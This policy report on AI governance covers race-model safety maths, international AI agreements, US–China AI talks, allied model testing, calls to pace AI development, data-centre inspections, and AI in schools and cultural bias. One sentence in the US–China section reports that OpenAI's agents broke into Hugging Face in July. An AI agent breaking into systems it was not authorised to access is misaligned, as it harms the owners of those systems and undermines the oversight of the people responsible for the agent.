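Armstrong and colleagues do not consider laws, but their assumptions cover a simple case. Suppose one of the two hostile teams is American and the other Chinese. The US government requires its company by law to take full precautions, and the Chinese company knows this. If the Chinese company chooses safety *s*, its chance of winning is 1 − *s*²/2, so its chance of success is *s* − *s*³/2. Its chance of success is highest when *s* is about 0.82, well above the 0.5 it would choose in an open race.

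| | American success | Chinese success | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company restrained | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Only the American company restrained | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| Both restrained | 50% | 50% | 0% |

By these numbers, one-sided restraint helps even the country that adopts it, because a rival under less pressure takes fewer risks. This contradicts the common argument that a country gains nothing by slowing down alone. But China gains far more than the United States does, and a government that mainly wants to stay ahead would not accept that. The calculation also assumes that the Chinese company fears a disaster as much as the American one and judges the risk correctly, which officials in Washington may doubt.

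The middle row also shows what happens when one side secretly breaks an agreement. A Chinese company that promised full precautions but cut them to 0.82 would raise its chance of success from 50% to 54%, while the American company's would fall from 50% to 33%. The honest side loses much more than the cheat gains, so before signing it will want a way to check that the other side is complying.

Rivalry is easier to manage within one country, where the government can end the race among developers by applying the same rule to all of them. The companies cannot easily end it themselves, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

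### What governments and companies have signed

Most of the international commitments on advanced AI are statements of intent:

| Date | Agreement | Who joined | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first, later 20 | None |
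| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | The United States, Britain, the EU and others, but not China | Binds states that ratify it |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused | None |
| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | The General Assembly, without a vote | Creates UN bodies but no duties for developers |
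| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty on the list. It requires governments to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply directly to public authorities, while each country decides how to deal with private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries may exempt national security work. A country that ratified it would not have to limit training runs. The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers, but it applies to one market and is not an agreement between rivals.

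In Seoul, the companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would deal with severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. They did better at keeping the first promise. According to METR, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by early 2025, and California has since required large developers to publish one.

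The promise to stop has proved weaker. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and that critics cited this decision when they called the company "not a safe AI company". In the race model, a law reassures a rival because the rival can count on it, which it cannot do with a promise that a company can withdraw.

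Companies mostly kept their promise to let governments test new models, at least until September 2026. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

The UN has brought in more countries but has less influence over developers. Its 40-member scientific panel assesses evidence but cannot give orders. The United States voted against the members' appointment in February 2026. The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI rules, first met in July, about a week after Washington allowed Fable 5 back on the market. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists minimum requirements for global governance,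 including monitoring, shared information, kill switches for models and emergency channels between governments. It calls such a minimum "a non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies.

Heads of AI companies sat with national leaders at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, the same month that Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. Joining such a discussion lets a company be heard but doesn't oblige it to do anything. Companies may also have international influence without treaties. Segal notes that they could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain what governments do, at home and abroad. In Seoul, for example, the governments left each company to set its own limits on risk.

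### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks then stopped. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Beijing in May 2026 promised to end a two-year freeze.

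Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in earlier talks China treated AI, like climate change before it, partly as a way to stabilise its whole relationship with the United States, while the American side treated it as a matter of national security and technology. After the Beijing summit, China announced the new dialogue as a formal result, but Washington at first issued no statement of its own, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did, however, speak of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

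During Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

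Commentaries in Chinese media proposed ways to fill this gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue* (玉渊谭天) argues that the two sides must first define a "major risk". They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The article also quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks California could build trust with China faster than Washington could. In a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

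An agreement between governments to report AI incidents depends on companies reporting to their governments. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI knew before the US government did. Even if the channel had existed then, the government could not have warned Beijing until it learned what had happened. Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents, which provides part of the reporting such an agreement needs.

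Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement is also limited to "major" operations, so a single drone could still kill people without approval in an operation that nobody considers major. Still, the position is awkward for the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic nine months earlier for refusing to let Claude be used in lethal autonomous warfare.

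So far, the United States and China have discussed accidents, criminals and autonomous weapons, on which they can cooperate without either giving up its competitive position. Both have kept the competition itself out of the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened the limits on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that American developers' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

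The Treasury secretary also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be the most useful part of the dialogue, because sharing ways to test for dangerous behaviour makes everyone's models safer without revealing how to build a better one. Tests of hacking ability are an exception, since a good test can also serve as a list of attacks to try.

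### Can allies still test American models?

Conner asked whether the US testing framework stops developers from sharing models with allied governments. The framework is still secret, so the question remains open.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The reason given was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

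On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had since dropped the request and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British testing before release can therefore go ahead, but it depends on a decision that the White House could quickly reverse.

Britain has no legal right of access to companies' AI models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. A law granting access would help if a company refused for its own reasons. But if the US government forbade an American company to share a model, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and it has far more to lose in the United States.

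Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about AI risks and explore joint evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). The partnership could save both countries work, but it gives neither a right to see an American model.

Restrictions on sharing can also make allies less safe. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were using Mythos to look for security flaws when Lutnick's June order cut them off. Yet within weeks the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance for chip supplies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the AI restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told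 Axios that trusted partners should help shape such controls instead of having them imposed.

China's controls affect foreign testers differently. Its October draft lets developers publish models with an automatic license, so a British tester can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, though only after release. To examine a closed American model, the same tester needs the company's cooperation and no objection from the White House. If Beijing later restricts its best models, as officials discussed in July, foreign testers could lose access to frontier models in both countries.

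### The 2026 calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They were asking for the ability to slow development, which governments would need whether or not they used it.

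Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the developers, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

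How much a developer would lose during the waiting period depends on how fast its rivals are improving. On the trend METR measured, a foreign rival's time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90 days. Zhipu may have been only five months behind Mythos Preview. One 90-day wait would use up more than half of such a lead, and two in a row would use up all of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because during the wait researchers could keep working with older models and the developer could still sell the new one.

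David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, usually by making them too expensive for newcomers to follow, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had been circulating a bill the month before that would have made it hard for the government to block a model. But the waiting period would most affect the company with the strongest model, which was Anthropic according to several independent rankings in November. It would not affect a small start-up that had no model to hold back.

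Whether Sacks is right depends on the law's details. A law that applied only above a high threshold of capability would mainly restrain the companies that proposed it. If every developer had to pay for evaluators and outside tests, the largest could easily afford them, but their small competitors might not survive the expense. The proposal could also benefit leading developers without being deceptive. In the race model, every team is better off when all take more precautions, so a company can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone.

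### Inspectors in the data centre

A limit on training is of little use if nobody can tell whether developers are obeying it. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check their snapshots against the developer's declared runs, partly by repeating short stretches of training. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

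Inspectors could examine a random sample of a developer's chips instead of every chip. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, 1% would have been about 12,000 H100-equivalents. However, the sample would miss the chips used for the run if the developer left them off the list it gave inspectors.

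An inspection under an AI treaty would need the cooperation of several parties. The developer has the training records and the code, but a cloud company such as Amazon often owns the chips and the building. The host state controls entry to the site, and the United States licenses the export of most of the chips. A treaty that only developers signed would not give inspectors access to a data center owned by Amazon.

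An inspection could also reveal too much. A developer would not want a rival state's inspectors near its weights, and the race model suggests that rivals may take more risks if they learn how close they are to each other. A good inspection would therefore confirm that a developer had stayed within the limits while revealing as little as possible about what its models can do. Revealing capabilities matters less if the agreement is reliable, because developers then cannot respond to a close rival by cutting precautions.

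### Do companies need a formal seat?

Bremmer and Suleyman's idea of letting companies sign agreements has a precedent in the International Labour Organization, a UN agency where delegates of employers and workers vote on treaties alongside governments. Only governments can ratify those treaties and be bound by them. Rules against money laundering give private companies less say. Governments agree on the standards in the Financial Action Task Force, where banks have no vote, but banks still have to check their customers' identities.

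One argument for including AI companies in negotiations is that their engineers understand how a developer might hide a training run, and inspectors need that knowledge to design checks that work. Companies will also influence an agreement whether or not they take part, as they influenced Trump's June executive order. If they argued their case in a public session, others could at least respond.

A company's signature on an international agreement would add much less than a state's. A new developer could enter the race the following year without having signed anything, and new owners of a company that had signed might no longer support the agreement. DeepSeek's signature would be worth little unless Beijing approved, and Beijing's approval would make it almost unnecessary. The governments that matter most can already compel companies, as they did in the Fable 5 and Manus cases.

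Inspectors need a right of entry that does not depend on the company's consent. METR saw Anthropic's private data only because the company allowed it, and Britain's testers lost access to new models after one request from the White House. An agreement could avoid both problems if each state passed a law opening its companies' data centres to inspectors and promised the other states not to block inspections. Companies could help write the technical rules and take part in the talks, without a veto over either.

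Britain may try to start negotiations on something like this. The parliamentary committee is collecting evidence on how the country could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies. Britain would bring experienced testers to those talks, but the United States and China control most of the companies and chips a convention would have to cover.

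## Who decides which AI is used in schools and whose culture it reflects?

Ministries choose which AI their schools buy, but the developer decides most of how it behaves, and many pupils have already picked a chatbot themselves. In early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper-secondary pupils in one study had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of the teachers in the same study had never used it at work, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in Estonia's newspaper for teachers, Õpetajate Leht. So when a ministry buys an AI for its schools, it is usually trying to replace a tool that pupils already use.

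### Four national programmes

Estonia has the best-documented programme, AI Leap. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that the programme's first year covered all 154 upper-secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. The budget was €4 million, or €200 per pupil, including teacher training and research. Teachers received premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in August 2025. Pupils waited until late January 2026 because schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December.

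The pupils' app, Iti, runs on ChatGPT. Ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay about Greek gods when a pupil asks for one, but Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes, and the programme adjusts Iti when it doesn't meet them.

Estonia also wanted to offer a European chatbot. It negotiated with Mistral, but an education ministry official said in The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that the French company's product wasn't ready. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on pupils' data and to store it in agreed data centres.

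Greece has a looser arrangement. In September 2025 its government signed a memorandum with OpenAI and the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charity that runs the pilot day to day. OpenAI (2025) announced that a task force from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the foundation would oversee the pilot, but did not state a price. The pilot covers 20 schools, and the government plans to expand it nationwide if it succeeds, according to iefimerida's *Greece Partners with OpenAI to Bring AI Tools to Public Schools*.

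In December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI announced that they would bring the company's chatbot, Grok, to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X, after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions to put less weight on avoiding offence.

China made AI lessons compulsory without choosing one national supplier. Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year. National guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended chatbots on their own. Schools can use only models that the state has approved for public use, which in practice means Chinese ones.

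| Programme | Supplier | Pupils | Agreement | Pupils' data | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | OpenAI, Google | About 20,000 in the first year | Contracts | No training on it; agreed data centres | The list of suppliers stays open |
| Greece | OpenAI | Pilot in 20 schools | Non-binding memorandum | EU law and national rules | Either side can walk away |
| El Salvador | xAI | Over 1 million planned | Partnership | No terms in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |
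| Beijing | Approved Chinese developers | All primary and secondary pupils | City requirement | Chinese law | Schools can change products but cannot drop the lessons |

Because its memorandum with OpenAI is non-binding, Greece can leave easily but has little protection if OpenAI changes its terms. Greek law partly makes up for this. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a ministerial decision of May 2026 that makes AI optional in secondary schools, puts teachers in charge of supervising it, and bans fully automated assessment and the profiling of pupils. Each school must also appoint an AI coordinator. These rules cover any supplier, so they would still apply if Greece switched to another chatbot. But they came two months after pupils were due to start using ChatGPT, according to the timetable in Greek Reporter's *Greece Launches “AI in Schools” Program to Bring ChatGPT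 Edu Into Classrooms* (2025).

### Do pupils learn more?

Nobody yet knows whether Estonia's app helps pupils learn. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs. It planned to report results in late 2026. OpenAI's involvement gives the researchers access to the product, but it also means the supplier is helping to assess what it sells.

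Early use was modest. By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated their accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. These weekly users were fewer than one in five of the pupils with access. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its education product "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia, but that figure evidently counts everyone with access.

PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a later OpenAI report, compares the company's figures with the original surveys. In one survey, 182 pupils gave Iti an average of 3.07 out of 5, and more would advise others against it than would recommend it. Teachers were happier with AI. Of 828 who replied, 794 had used it at work, and those who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week. These are the teachers' own guesses, and time saved on preparing lessons isn't evidence that the lessons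 got better.

A low rating may not be a bad sign for Iti, since a tutor that makes pupils think is less pleasant to use than one that does their homework. The best evidence for Estonia's approach comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam without it than pupils who had never had one. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had prepared, largely removed the harm but did not raise scores above those of pupils without a chatbot.

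A trial in Nigeria's Edo State had a far better result. Pupils attended a six-week after-school programme that combined AI tutoring with structured lessons and help from teachers. World Bank researchers estimated that the pupils made one and a half to two years of typical progress, according to Ya Libnan's *Six weeks, remarkable progress* (2026). But the comparison group received only its usual schooling, so the trial shows that the whole programme worked, not how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the extra lessons.

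Such experiments are rare. Stanford researchers reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none from American schools, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). American school districts have little evidence to guide them and have made opposite choices. New York and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms in 2026, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school pupils.

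PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, adds evidence that is much larger in scale but weaker. Pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, warned that this does not show that chatbots caused the difference, since struggling pupils may ask for more help. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that scores were lower where AI wrote the essay, unless lessons had taught pupils to check its work.

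Teaching may therefore matter more than which company a ministry chooses. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries, 79% had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received any guidance on using it. Among pupils without a teacher's guidance, 36% let AI do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. As with PISA, this doesn't establish that guidance caused the difference, because teachers who give it may differ in other ways too.

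### How a cheap tool becomes hard to leave

A developer that gives a school free or discounted access benefits even if it never trains on pupils' data, because the school then finds it hard to switch to a competitor. Teachers build lessons around the product, pupils get used to it, officials learn to administer it, and staff earn certificates in using it. Serious Insights, a technology analysis site, argues that OpenAI's international education programme also makes the company part of a country's evidence base and qualifications system, so that one supplier's plans can come to serve as the national strategy.

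A calculation shows how much such habits are worth. Suppose a ministry pays €2 a month for each of 20,000 pupils, or €480,000 a year. After three years the supplier triples the price, which adds €960,000 a year, while a competitor still charges €2. To switch, the ministry must retrain 4,900 teachers for two days each at €200 a day, which costs €1.96 million. The ministry would need about two years to recover that cost, so a minister who faces an election sooner may well accept the higher price.

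School deals reverse the obsolescing bargain over data centres, because the country makes the investment that can't be moved. A ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs, especially if it is an early customer. Estonia's government was the first to adopt ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, and OpenAI has since used the country to advertise the product to others. That helps explain why Estonia got an app built to its own psychologists' criteria, even though it had only 20,000 pupils to offer.

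AI Leap also commissioned the University of Tartu's ethics centre to list what could go wrong. The 12 risks in AI Leap's published summary include a price rise that the state budget could not cover, a service failure that interrupts teaching, and an outside supplier whose model conveys values that conflict with Estonia's. The analysis also lists the obvious remedy, an app built with Estonia's own skills and computers, as a risk because it might be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service.

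Estonia's AI Leap also depends on private donors. According to Ülemiste City, a Tallinn business district that gave €3,700, the state covers half the budget and will keep doing so as long as private donors consider the programme necessary and pay their share. This gives donors a say in whether the programme survives, although parliament could fund all of it for less than many countries spend on a single school building.

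Fotopoulou's *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?* connects Greek schools' dependence on ChatGPT Edu to Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic. That order did not affect ChatGPT Edu, and she notes no sign of a ban on it. She is more persuasive about how Greece decided to use the tool. Teachers, parents and pupils had little part in the decision, as 22 civil society organisations and experts complained in March 2026, and the public school system that has to use the tool is short of teachers.

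### What a ministry can demand

Brazil shows that a government can insist on evidence before buying AI for its schools. Officials let the economists Ferman, Lima and Riva randomly choose which of 178 public schools received Letrus, a program that gives pupils automatic feedback on their essays. The economists found that the program raised scores on the essay in the national university entrance exam by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small but useful gain, and that a more expensive version with human graders did no better. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) holds up the trial as a model for donors who buy before testing.

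Even OpenAI now advises governments, in its November 2026 report, to require independent evaluations that the supplier cannot refuse. It also states that account activations, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. A ministry could hold OpenAI to this by writing the evaluation into the contract and choosing the researchers itself.

It could also ask for a price limit that lasts beyond the trial, and for lesson materials and pupils' records in a format that a competitor's product can read. Two suppliers are safer than one if teachers use both. In a spring 2026 survey of almost 800 Estonian teachers, most used ChatGPT and a third also used Gemini. The 19 criteria Estonia already has may be its most useful asset. They describe how a tutor should behave but don't require a particular model, so the country can apply them to an open-weight model if OpenAI becomes too expensive.

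The main reason to bargain at all is that if the state doesn't steer AI in schools, the market and private companies will, as AI Leap's head, Ivo Visak, says in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The programme's reach is still limited. It expanded to vocational and basic schools in autumn 2026, but basic-school pupils do not get Iti, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Visak acknowledges that these younger children use AI on a massive scale anyway, so which AI they use still depends on their own choices and on which companies offer free accounts.

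### How a model acquires a culture

The developer's choices shape a model's habits at several stages. Pre-training text is mostly English, so it contains far more American school essays, court cases and recipes than Estonian ones. Post-training then rewards answers that raters prefer or that fit principles the developer has chosen. Finally, the developer adds hidden instructions to each conversation. A few lines of these instructions can change a model's answers drastically, as happened when Grok praised Hitler.

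A model can spread American values without anyone intending it to. Suppose a pupil in Tallinn asks whether to move away for university or stay near an ill grandmother. A model that learned mainly from American advice columns may put personal ambition first, even if it answers in perfect Estonian. The Tartu analysis raises this concern, and Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reports that AI Leap works with the Institute of the Estonian Language to check how well models fit the country's language and culture.

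Researchers can measure a model's cultural bias by asking it the same questions that pollsters ask people. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey answers from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the later models to answer as a person from a particular country or territory, the answers moved closer to the local survey answers for 71–81% of the places studied. For the rest, the instruction did not help or made the match worse, perhaps because the models relied on stereotypes.

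A model that speaks a language well does not necessarily reflect its speakers' views. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models' responses in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the World Values Survey. Among Google's open Gemma models, those that were better at a language also tended to match its speakers' opinions more closely. OpenAI's models showed no such relationship. Iti replies only in Estonian outside language lessons, which protects the language but, on this evidence, may do little to protect Estonian culture.

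The language of the question can still change the answer. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's Ernie in English and Chinese, repeating each question 100 times. Both models put more weight on relationships and explained behaviour more by its context in Chinese than in English. GPT also recommended different advertising slogans in Chinese, favouring ones about a family's future over ones about the customer's own peace of mind. A bilingual pupil could therefore get different advice from the same model by switching languages.

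All three studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. Survey questions also measure stated opinions, whereas most pupils ask for help with schoolwork such as algebra. The studies establish that a model has cultural leanings by default and that a user can partly change them, but they do not show that these leanings influence pupils.

A small country can sometimes influence a model by helping to train it. In 2023 Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and about 40 volunteers wrote and rated answers. That gave the language a better chance of surviving in a digital world, but OpenAI still owned the model and could decide what later versions would learn.

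### Political rules on answers

China regulates chatbots' answers directly. Its 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets out how developers should test for this. They prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. A second test keeps cautious developers from building a chatbot that won't discuss China at all. For this test, they prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on.

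Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. State rules are the most likely explanation, but training data also contributes, because Chinese websites had already removed much of the material a model could have learned from.

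A foreign school that downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets any censorship built into the weights, but not the filters the developer runs on its own website. It can also try to train the censorship out. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Few schools could do this themselves, but one university or company could do it for many schools.

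The US government uses its purchasing power to influence the answers language models give. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A company that breaks its contract terms may have to pay for its model's removal.

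The order is far weaker than China's rules. It covers only federal purchases, so a company may still sell any model to the public, and suppliers can comply largely by disclosing their instructions and test results. However, an official who decides which views are neutral is also making a political judgment, and the order's choice of example shows which views it targets. The order could also affect people who don't vote in American elections, such as pupils in Athens. Maintaining separate political settings for each customer is expensive, so a developer might change its main model for everyone to satisfy the US government.

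### Public models

A government that dislikes both options can pay for a model of its own. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak, and about 40% of it was not in English. A ministry could inspect such a model's training data, which it cannot do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

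Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models. Its developers trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, while Anthropic was using roughly 300 times that number of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers Apertus to businesses, and anyone can try it through a public website, but it has far fewer users than ChatGPT. So far it has been more useful to researchers and to organisations that must account for their data than to ordinary pupils.

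Singapore chose a cheaper method with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The national programme AI Singapore at first trained small models from scratch, and later trained existing open-weight models further on regional text. The technology company GoTo and the mobile operator Indosat built an Indonesian model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION and launched it in 2024, which is one of the clearest signs that SEA-LION is being used.

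Recent SEA-LION models start from Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, so Singapore adds local knowledge to a model that already has American or Chinese tendencies. It also relies on those companies to keep publishing new weights. The education ministry does not depend on SEA-LION alone. It joined OpenAI's education programme in May 2026 and is working with the company on tools that help pupils learn their mother tongues. A sensible compromise for a small country with several languages may be to use a public model where culture matters most and a commercial one for tasks that demand the most ability.

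### UNESCO and academic exchange

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is the obvious place for countries to agree on such questions. In 2021, all 193 of its members at the time adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which calls on governments to protect cultural and linguistic diversity. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI recommends a minimum age of 13 for independent use in classrooms, and in 2024 it published frameworks for what pupils and teachers should know about AI. None of this is binding, but a poor country's ministry may still find the guidance valuable because the alternative is often advice from a company trying to sell it a product.

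UNESCO convened independent experts on AI and culture, who presented their report at a world conference of culture ministers in Barcelona in 2025. They were concerned about artists' pay as well as languages, because a developer can train a model on a country's songs and films without paying the people who made them. UNESCO can publicise such complaints but cannot make a company license the work.

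Rivalry between states is now weakening UNESCO. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of December 2026, and a White House spokesperson accused UNESCO of supporting "woke" causes. The United States provides about 8% of UNESCO's budget and is home to most frontier developers. Its departure will give China more influence in the organisation by default. UNESCO's members had already agreed in 2023 to put a new institute for science and technology education in Shanghai.

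Joint research between the United States and China has also narrowed. When the two countries renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. American and Chinese scientists can still write papers together outside the agreement, but a university that fears an investigation may discourage them.

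Chinese students face similar obstacles. A 2020 US proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, and within weeks Trump said they were welcome. Their number in the United States fell 29%, from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25. The pandemic, the cost of studying there and improved universities in China explain part of the fall.

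Fewer students mean fewer recruits for American developers, and China's travel curbs on AI staff further slow the movement of researchers between the two countries. Researchers who had once shared a laboratory could also have helped each country understand how the other tests its models, a subject the two governments have only begun to discuss.
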